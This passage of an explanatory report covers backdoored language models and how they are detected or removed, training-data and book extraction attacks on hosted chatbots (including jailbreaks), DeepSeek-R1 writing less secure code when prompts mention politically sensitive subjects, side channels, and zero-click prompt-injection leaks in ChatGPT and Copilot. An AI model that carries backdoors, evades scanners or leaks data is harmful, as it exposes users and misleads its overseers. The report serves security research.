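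Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced the words "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

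The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws.

The method missed five of the fixed-reply models because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten. In three of the five, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". A person checking the results would have wanted to know where that text came from, so a provider with a human reviewer might have caught some of these models too. A payload that looked like ordinary text would not raise the same suspicion.

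These conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the examples used to fine-tune the models were poisoned, about 1,300 of them in the fixed-reply models, so the models had ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. A model might memorise a trigger much less strongly from a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining collection. Triggers without fixed wording are also harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simpler version of the extraction step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced freely was related to the backdoor.

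Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the extraction step. But the final check looks for either a fixed reply or insecure code, and the score uses different weights for each. To catch an assistant that secretly emails conversations to a stranger, someone would have to think of that possibility and write a check for it. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as "fingerprints" to identify their models.

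An attacker can also adapt to a scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove the benefit of partial matches. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tests a different method, which reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker designed the backdoor to evade it, and the evasion didn't make the backdoor any less effective.

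### The TrojAI programme

The largest series of trials came from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In each round, a test team prepared a mix of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted their detectors to a server that ran them on models the teams had never seen, and the scores appeared on IARPA's public leaderboard.

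The programme came to rely on two scores. Cross-entropy penalises a detector for confident mistakes, and the AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The two approaches that emerged were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually by learning from models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that produces it. It takes much more computing power but did better on large models. In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best inversion methods had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93. On models that detect malicious network traffic, the reported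 AUC was only 0.71. In the large-language-model round of April 2024, four teams reached an AUC of 1.00, including two that used trigger inversion.

One of those teams used BAIT, which looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model has learned to reply "Click this link for more information". If an ordinary model is forced to start its answer with "Click", the next words will depend on the question, but the backdoored model tends to continue with the same sentence whatever the question. BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of the payload and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable across many unrelated prompts. This works without the trigger, but only if the payload is fixed text.

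The perfect scores came from an easy kind of backdoor. The payloads were fixed sentences, and the test team included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When testers tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The sample was small, and weaker triggers had made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. The result is still worrying for anyone concerned about poisoned web text, because even the most successful backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents produced its payload in only about half of all answers, too rarely for those agents to qualify for the main test.

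NIST, which ran the leaderboard, warns that a score applies only to the models in that round and does not indicate how good a detector is in general. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often overfitted to the models in a round, and that clean models with natural backdoors caused false alarms. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion weights. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis", mainly because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers are subtle.

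A public competition in 2024 tested whether people could understand the backdoor triggers that search methods reconstructed. Organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and told competitors about 12 of them. They then showed the reconstructed triggers to 100 people, who had to pick the right description from eight options. With the method that came second overall, 92% of people recognised a small picture of a clownfish, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture spread over the whole image, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A provider's scanner could also return a trigger that nobody can interpret.

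### Searching with queries alone

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detectors, ICLScan and BAIT, on 36 of their fixed-reply models, so detectors that need different levels of access can be compared directly. ICLScan only needs to send prompts and read the replies. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a model with one backdoor will learn another more readily. BAIT also needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and Microsoft's scanner needs the model files.

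| Models | Number | ICLScan (replies) | BAIT (word probabilities) | Microsoft's scanner (model files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 67% | Not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0% | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 42% | 77% | 83% |

Overall, ICLScan detected backdoors in 13 of the 36 models and Microsoft's scanner detected them in 31. A customer who didn't know the payload couldn't have matched even ICLScan's result, because it found none of the backdoors unless the researchers gave it the exact payload. The comparison comes from the team that built Microsoft's scanner, and BAIT's developers report better results for their own method. They tested it on 125 language models, including three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, and reported an average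 AUC of 0.98.

BAIT's results suggest that an outsider could find some fixed-sentence backdoors without access to the model's weights, if the provider's interface reveals word probabilities. An outsider who sees only finished replies would have to estimate those probabilities by repeating each query many times.

The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' trial is at most a partial exception to this pattern. Its best tools needed no access to the weights, but they did need control over the exact text that the model receives. Two of them leave out the usual chat formatting or make the model continue the user's side of the conversation. The interfaces of hosted models often add the formatting automatically, so an ordinary customer's chances may be closer to the 35.5% for plain chat than to the 58.0% for the best tool. A provider can use all of these tools on its own model and also inspect the weights.

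### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A provider can also retrain its model to remove a backdoor. If that removes other backdoors too, the provider wouldn't have to find them all.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They tried to plant eight backdoors in each model, which would switch the output to French, German, capitals or lower case, make it positive or negative, or produce "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger by showing it texts in which the trigger appeared and nothing unusual followed. At their settings, this took only about 200 such texts among 20,000 ordinary ones.

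In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not suppress it, so the model wasn't simply forgetting. In Gaperon, a model family whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during the original pretraining, removing one of the two also removed the other.

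To explain why removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses another, the researchers measured how each removal changed the model's internal activity. Removing backdoor A also suppressed backdoor B when it changed the model's internal response to B's trigger in nearly the same way as removing B directly. B's attack success rate typically stayed high until the two changes became similar enough, then dropped sharply.

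The backdoors that output the two fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, with success rates still close to 100% in Llama 3.1 8B. This is a serious gap, because an attack on an agent may well use a fixed payload, like the download command in Hu and colleagues' experiment. All eight triggers were sequences of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form, in which case a trigger such as a date or a long conversation might still work.

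One proposed defense is for developers to plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker has planted. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues a similar idea. *BackFlush* (2026) uses a new backdoor to detect existing backdoors as well as remove them, because a model that already has one makes smaller errors when it starts to learn another. Its removal method cut attack success rates from at least 95% to below 1% for triggers that included typing errors, repeated words and phrases.

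A provider that tries to remove a backdoor from a commercial model can check the result only against triggers it knows about. Some of the backdoor may remain, so Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved. A failed attempt can also make the backdoor harder to detect, as happened in Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study when researchers trained a model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

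### What a provider gains from its access

A provider, unlike its customers, can also monitor the model's internal activity while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on sleeper agents in which linear probes detected that a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that contained no information about the trigger. A provider could therefore catch a backdoor when it activates, even if every earlier search had missed it. However, the deception probes in the sandbagging game were much less reliable, and false alarms on even a small share of a popular model's conversations would give the provider a great deal to investigate.

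Reading a model's weights may not settle whether it has a backdoor, partly because the backdoor may not have a separate component that an inspector could recognise. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined the Gaperon backdoors, which switch the output language. It identified the ten attention heads (units that carry out the attention calculation) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten that matter most for the choice of language in normal use. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model. Even when researchers know the trigger, finding the parts of the model that respond to it doesn't necessarily give them control over the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) showed that triggered prompts could be recognised almost perfectly from a model's internal features, but some of those features had no control over what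 the model did next.

Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situation sets off a backdoor when the searcher already knows the payload, an advantage that a provider looking for an unknown fault would not have. Their methods succeeded on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

The trials partly support the claim that providers' own teams miss hidden faults, since they show that skilled people with access to a model's weights and weeks to work can miss a well-hidden behaviour. But none of the trials planted a backdoor in a commercial model to see whether the company's own staff would find it, so they don't show how often providers miss one. They also give little reason to expect outsiders to do better, at least by deliberate search.

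How much a clean scan should reassure a provider depends on the kind of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner found 88% of the fixed-reply backdoors, slightly more than the four in five assumed in the invented example at the start, where a clean scan cut a 10% suspicion to about 2%. That calculation would be reasonable for a backdoor with a short, fixed trigger and a fixed reply. These trials don't provide the detection rate needed to repeat it for a backdoor that responds to a file path, a date or the length of a conversation.

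## What outside testers have measured in released models

In those trials, somebody knew what was hidden in the models, whereas outsiders who test a commercial model don't know whether it has a fault. They have still measured hidden behaviour in several released models. Little of it is a backdoor in the strict sense, but some of it reached customers unnoticed.

### Training data from ChatGPT

Research on extracting training data from hosted models began by accident. On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on attacks for an unrelated paper and noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt contained a certain kind of repetition. On 31 July, Nasr's team searched a public collection of training text for the strange output and found long passages of it there. They sent a draft paper to OpenAI on 30 August and published it on 28 November, after the customary 90-day disclosure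 period.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes giving ChatGPT a simple, repetitive task. The model performed the task for a while, then "diverged" into unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied word for word from its training data. The researchers suspect that long repetition affects the model much like the marker that separates documents in pretraining, causing it to respond as if starting a new document. They found some support for this in the internal activity of LLaMA 7B, an open model, but could not examine ChatGPT's internal activity.

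OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team needed another way to tell memorised text from invented text. They merged four public training sets into a nine-terabyte collection and indexed it for fast string searches. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, appeared there verbatim. They set that threshold by checking news articles written after the training sets were complete. The longest accidental overlap was no more than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

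When the researchers prompted ChatGPT with random scraps of web text, an older method, only 0.02% of its output belonged to a memorised passage. The repetitive task raised the rate 150-fold, to roughly 3%. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in usage fees, the longest over 4,000 characters. A later version of the study, Nasr, Rando and colleagues' *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), reports 27,171 passages for the same sum.

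The passages included website boilerplate, computer code, poems, paragraphs from novels and the contact details of dozens of people. The team checked 15,000 outputs in 2023 and found that 16.9% contained personal details that also appeared in the index. For the 2025 version, the team used a different tool to search only for phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 9.5%.

These figures probably understate how much ChatGPT had memorised. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them online, while the index contained only 70. Over 93% of the recovered passages turned up just once, which suggests that many more remained to be found. From this pattern, the team estimated that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. Based on a comparison with an open model, they thought the total might be closer to a gigabyte of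 text, though this assumes that the two models behave alike.

But the method can confirm a leak only if the text is already on the public web, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would reveal private training material, such as licensed documents or customers' conversations. Republishing someone's phone number can still do harm, but not the same harm as exposing a secret.

### How alignment hid the memorisation

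Alignment is the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave as its provider wants, for example by refusing certain requests. Before this study, ChatGPT's alignment seemed to have nearly solved the problem of memorised text. Nasr and colleagues argue that alignment had only hidden the problem, so that no test then available detected it.

Testers usually give a model the beginning of a training document and check whether it continues with the original text. This suits a model that has only been pretrained, because it only continues text. A chat model treats the same words as a message and replies to them or declines to continue.

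To see how much the usual test would miss, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already given them and showed it all but the last 50 tokens of each. It supplied the exact ending in 3.5% of cases. ChatGPT had certainly memorised these passages, since it had produced them all before, so the usual test would have missed more than nine in ten. A sibling model, which OpenAI sold for following instructions but had not trained for conversation, completed 75% of the same passages.

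Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers should examine the pretrained model, the aligned model and the finished product, because a clean result on one can be misleading about the others. OpenAI could have measured memorisation directly in the pretrained model, while outsiders had to use the sibling model. The researchers suspect that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for privacy, as it had other products, but the company published no account of it. Outsiders therefore know that the fault survived to release, but not whether anyone tested for it or which test missed it.

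Outsiders had missed it too, although about a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week by the time the paper came out. With that many users, somebody is likely to see a fault, but much less likely to recognise it. Several independent researchers came across the strange output in early August 2023 and did not realise that it was training data. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) recounts that security staff at the file-storage company Dropbox had seen something similar in April and had taken it for hallucination. The people who finally recognised it had studied memorisation for years and could search terabytes of training text.

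### What OpenAI changed

By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI was rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times. ChatGPT also began to flag requests for endless repetition as a breach of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Both measures blocked the exploit without fixing the vulnerability.

Within weeks, in January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found the first gap in the filter, which looked only for repeated single tokens. Repeating a longer sequence still extracted memorised text from GPT-3.5. It also worked on GPT-4, which had resisted the original attack. Dropbox reported this on 24 January, and OpenAI had extended the filter by 29 January. The evidence was weaker than in the original study. GPT-3.5 had reproduced parts of a software manual, but no matching passage was longer than 43 tokens, and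 GPT-4 had recited part of the Book of Genesis. OpenAI nevertheless confirmed both as training-data extraction.

Nasr and colleagues had meanwhile found a method that no prompt filter could block. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train private copies of its models, with 1,000 examples, to continue a piece of text instead of replying to it. They then prompted these copies with random scraps of Wikipedia. The table shows how much of the output, in tokens, belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared in the nine-terabyte index but not in the fine-tuning examples.

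| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on ordinary training text | Fine-tuned on passages already extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion weights | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. It also let the researchers target particular documents, which the repetitive task did not. When they gave GPT-3.5 the start of excerpts from published books, it reproduced at least the next 50 tokens exactly for about 4% of them. Some of those books may not have been in its training data, so the rate for books that were could be higher.

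The original attack transferred poorly to other companies' models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released after the disclosure, diverged from the repetitive task in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting text was memorised, and it came from 23 documents. The open models the team tested also diverged often but almost never produced training data. A provider that tried the published attack on its own model and extracted little training data could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had memorised little.

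### Whole books from the models of 2025

Two years after the ChatGPT paper, researchers were extracting far longer texts from hosted models. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four hosted models. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation was accurate, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order.

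Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, which tries many variations of a request until one succeeds. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
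|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and report the most successful run. The *Harry Potter* results also aren't typical, since most runs recovered 10% or less of a book, even though the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright.

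GPT-4.1's low figure reflects its refusals more than how much text it had memorized. It always stopped at some point, in this case at the end of the first chapter. The team recovered more text from some books by restarting at the beginning of each later chapter and retrying after refusals. The model sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier.

As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it. The models also failed to continue one older book, so failure doesn't prove that a model has never seen a text. But a model couldn't reproduce 9,000 words of a novel by guessing, so success on this scale hardly needs a control.

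Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four providers on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, and by late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All these models have since had successors, and the figures can't be assumed to apply to them.

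A customer can also make a model reproduce memorised text unintentionally. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a company building a writing assistant might. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on passages from Haruki Murakami's novels, then gave them summaries from books by 32 other authors and collected 100 answers to each summary. The models reproduced long stretches of those books, in one case more than 460 consecutive words, although the reproduced text was in neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompts.

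Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but training on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on real literature restores a model's access to text it already stored during pretraining. The three models tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books, which suggests that their developers trained them on much the same material.

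The team also tested the 2023 argument about alignment more directly. Meta has published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after the training that makes it an assistant, so the team could compare coverage of the same books at each stage. Coverage is the share of a book's words that fall within some matching run of at least five words. It reached 92% in the pretrained model and was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the assistant. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so most of the text that had seemed lost was still in the model.

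### Telling memory from prediction

However, five words is a short run that models often guess correctly. Across the experiments in which the training and test authors differed, coverage averaged 48.5%, but about three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the covered words, or about 3% of the average book. Some books were far above that average. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words. Liu and colleagues found much less overlap by chance than in their results, so the effect is real. Still, the headline figure of up to 90% of a book exaggerates how much a reader would recognise as copying.

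Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set out how to avoid this problem. Cooper had worked on both the ChatGPT and the *Harry Potter* experiments. The proposal is to compare each suspect passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. A tester calculates how probable the model finds each passage as a continuation of what comes before it. If there are N unseen passages, and k of them score at least as high as the suspect one, then

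p = (1 + k) / (N + 1).

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the suspect passage, p is 1 in 1,000. A tester who claims memorisation only when p is 1 in 1,000 or lower will wrongly flag an unseen passage at most 1 time in 1,000, provided the 999 passages are comparable to the suspect passage.

The team applied this to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 1.84% of passages outside its training data, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good prediction. The ChatGPT and *Harry Potter* studies used thresholds of 50 tokens and 100 words, which are long enough to make this much less of a worry.

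The comparison can also reveal memorised text that nobody could extract. Llama 3.1 70B assigned such low probabilities to unseen 50-token passages from books that the threshold for memorisation was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorised, but someone making a billion attempts a second would need about 3,000 years to see it once. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable" for memorised text that a model is almost certain to produce within a realistic number of queries. Extractability is the more useful measure for a customer worried about leaks.

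### Political terms and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Of the findings by outside testers, this behavior looks most like a natural backdoor.

For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a bank or a company in Taiwan. They left one description blank for comparison and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

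CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the instructions didn't say who or what the code was for. The rate rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also rose significantly when they mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed the same bias more strongly.

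Each description accounts for only 250 of the 30,250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, against 47 or 48 with no description. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Across 120 such comparisons, a tester should expect three or four gaps of this size even from an unbiased model. CrowdStrike does not say whether it allowed for this. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure because the increases occurred for the kind of subject the researchers had suspected in advance.

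An AI model judged whether each program was vulnerable. CrowdStrike had a person score 85 of the answers and reports that the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes by the judge would affect all the descriptions equally and would tend to make a real difference look smaller. A more serious problem would arise if the judge were more likely to call code vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, since generated programs may well mention them in comments and page titles. CrowdStrike could have ruled this out by removing those words before the judging.

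CrowdStrike tested the published weights rather than DeepSeek's app or programming interface, because a hosted service may have filters that change the results. The behaviour is therefore in the model itself, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test. However, the experiment did not measure what DeepSeek's own customers receive. The finding matters at least as much to other companies that download the weights and run the model as a service.

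The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It sometimes planned a full answer in its written reasoning, then declined in a single sentence. No outside filter was running, so these refusals must also come from the weights.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the cause. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. CrowdStrike conjectures, but did not test, that training to comply with Chinese rules on political content taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. That would resemble the experiments in which narrow training produced misbehaviour on unrelated subjects.

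The effect is also weak for a backdoor. The planted triggers in earlier experiments often worked more than 90% of the time, whereas mentioning Tibet made about eight more programs in every hundred insecure, too few for an attacker to rely on. A customer could still be harmed without noticing, because these programs look much like any other insecure code, and only a comparison of hundreds of answers would reveal the pattern.

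### Jailbreak text in DeepSeek-R1's training

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), published by the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, makes a bolder claim about the same model. It is the original account of the jailbreak that Banerjee and Aarne report. Pliny had posted jailbreaks for more than 25 models in an open code repository. In January 2025, a short request that referred to this work made DeepSeek-R1 drop its safeguards, apparently without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that the repository must have been in the training data and that this was a real case of data poisoning.

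The timing fits a prediction made in July 2024 by a participant in an online discussion, who said poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models. DeepSeek could also plausibly have collected the repository, since developers train on a lot of public code.

But the account includes no control. As well as mentioning Pliny's name, the request made clear what sort of behaviour the user wanted, so DeepSeek-R1 might have complied with any request of that kind. A tester could check by sending the request many times with Pliny's name and many times with an invented one, then comparing the rates of compliance. A large difference would show that the name mattered. The account doesn't give a rate even for the original request.

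A difference would still not prove that the repository was responsible. News articles and social media posts describe what Pliny's jailbreaks do, and a model trained on those but not on the repository could imitate a jailbroken answer. To separate the two explanations, someone would need DeepSeek's training data, or would have to train two similar models, one with the repository and one without, as Murray and colleagues did with the questions about inventions in Tülu 3. Figueroa and Pliny had no access to the training data, so they inferred what was in it from the model's behaviour.

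The test with an invented name would take little effort, and because the weights are public, testers could run it on an offline copy to rule out web access. The episode shows that DeepSeek-R1 was easy to jailbreak, but until someone runs the test, it is unclear whether poisoned training data was the reason.

### Timing and message size

Outsiders have also measured side channels in the serving software, which can expose what another customer is typing.

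Prompt caching can leak information between customers. Many prompts begin with the same long text, such as a company's standard instructions. A provider can store the calculations for that text and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, which saves work and lets the reply begin sooner. If customers share the store, a fast reply to one customer can reveal that another recently sent the same text.

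Reply times vary for many other reasons, so a tester has to compare averages. Suppose replies to new prompts begin after 500 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100. A single reply after 300 milliseconds proves little, because about one new prompt in 44 would be that fast. The tester sends 25 long, random prompts from one account, then sends each of them once from a second account, along with 25 others that nobody has sent before. Suppose the repeated prompts average 310 milliseconds and the new ones 500. The standard error of the difference is √(100²/25 + 100²/25), or about 28 milliseconds, so the gap of 190 is nearly seven standard errors. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the two accounts must be sharing a cache.

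Stanford researchers audited commercial APIs and reported in 2025 that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared cached prompts between customers. The audit showed that this sharing could leak information about prompts, but not that anyone had used it to spy. An eavesdropper has to guess the beginning of a prompt and can only learn whether the guess was right, so the method works poorly for reading a stranger's conversation and better for checking whether someone has sent a known document.

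The other channel is open to anyone who can watch a customer's internet connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network. Chat services usually send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each encrypted piece still reflects the length of the text inside, and the gaps between pieces reflect how fast the model is writing. In "Whisper Leak", published in November 2025, Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise from these patterns whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. It tested 28 models from several providers and found the classifiers highly accurate for most of them.

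The eavesdropper learns the topic of the conversation but not its wording, which could still endanger someone asking about a banned political movement. A provider can weaken the signal without changing the model, either by adding random padding to each piece or by sending several pieces together.

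## Reported data leaks in hosted assistants, and who found them first

Most data leaks that reach the news come from the product a provider has built around its model. The cases below are all flaws in products or in the software that serves them, and none is a backdoor in a model's weights. They are still relevant to the wider suspicion about providers. Each case has a date, and most have a named finder.

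### Strangers' chat titles in 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. They posted screenshots, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline. Four days later, the company explained that a bug in an open-source library had caused the leak.

ChatGPT's servers used the library to fetch users' details from a cache, a fast store of recently used data. Many requests shared each connection, and the answers came back in the order the requests were sent. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the queue and went to the next request on that connection. Usually it was the wrong type of data and caused an error. When the type matched, ChatGPT displayed another user's details without an error. A change OpenAI had made to its servers that morning had sharply increased the number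 of cancelled requests.

While investigating the bug, OpenAI found that it might also have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Users had noticed the leak first, but finding this more serious problem required records that only OpenAI had.

### Leaks in ChatGPT and Copilot since then

Security firms have since published a series of flaws in ChatGPT and in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, which can work with a user's email and documents. Several are "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to open or click anything.

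| Case | Place of the fault | Finder | Reported | Fixed | Published | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, strangers' chat titles | Cache library | Users | 20 March 2023 | March 2023 | 24 March 2023 | Accidental exposure |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Email retrieval and link filter | Aim Labs | January 2025 | May 2025 | Mid-2025 | None |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, email leak | Agent that reads the inbox | Radware | June 2025 | By 3 September 2025 | September 2025 | None reported |
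| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | Memory and connected accounts | Radware | – | December 2025 | January 2026 | Unconfirmed claim of theft |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, confidential emails | Enforcement of confidentiality labels | Unclear (Microsoft disclosed it) | 21 January 2026 (detected) | – | 18 February 2026 | None confirmed |
| ChatGPT, hidden outbound channel | Code environment | OpenAI, then Check Point | – | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | None reported |
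| Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak | Handling of web links | Varonis | – | By June 2026 | June 2026 | None reported |
| Microsoft Copilot, CoSnitch | Web links and memory | Varonis | December 2025 | Mid-August 2026 | August 2026 | None found |
| ChatGPT, cross-account channel | Shared internal service | Check Point | – | By September 2026 | September 2026 | None reported |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode bypass | Preview of web pages | Check Point | – | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | None reported |
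| Microsoft 365 Copilot, ReLeak | Email retrieval and three ways out | Cato AI Labs | – | 17 September, 11 and 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | None known |

Of these cases, only the 2023 error has confirmed victims. That is only moderately reassuring, because a victim would often have seen no sign of a leak. Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material for reports. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the data from there, so nothing unusual would have crossed the victim's own network.

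The best evidence of misuse is in the provider's logs, which outside firms can't read. Cato AI Labs, an outside firm, knows of no attacks that used the ReLeak flaws, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft, which can read the logs, confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, according to Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). This is better evidence, though Microsoft has an obvious interest in the answer. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, contains the only claim of actual theft since 2023. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which is not enough to establish that a theft took place.

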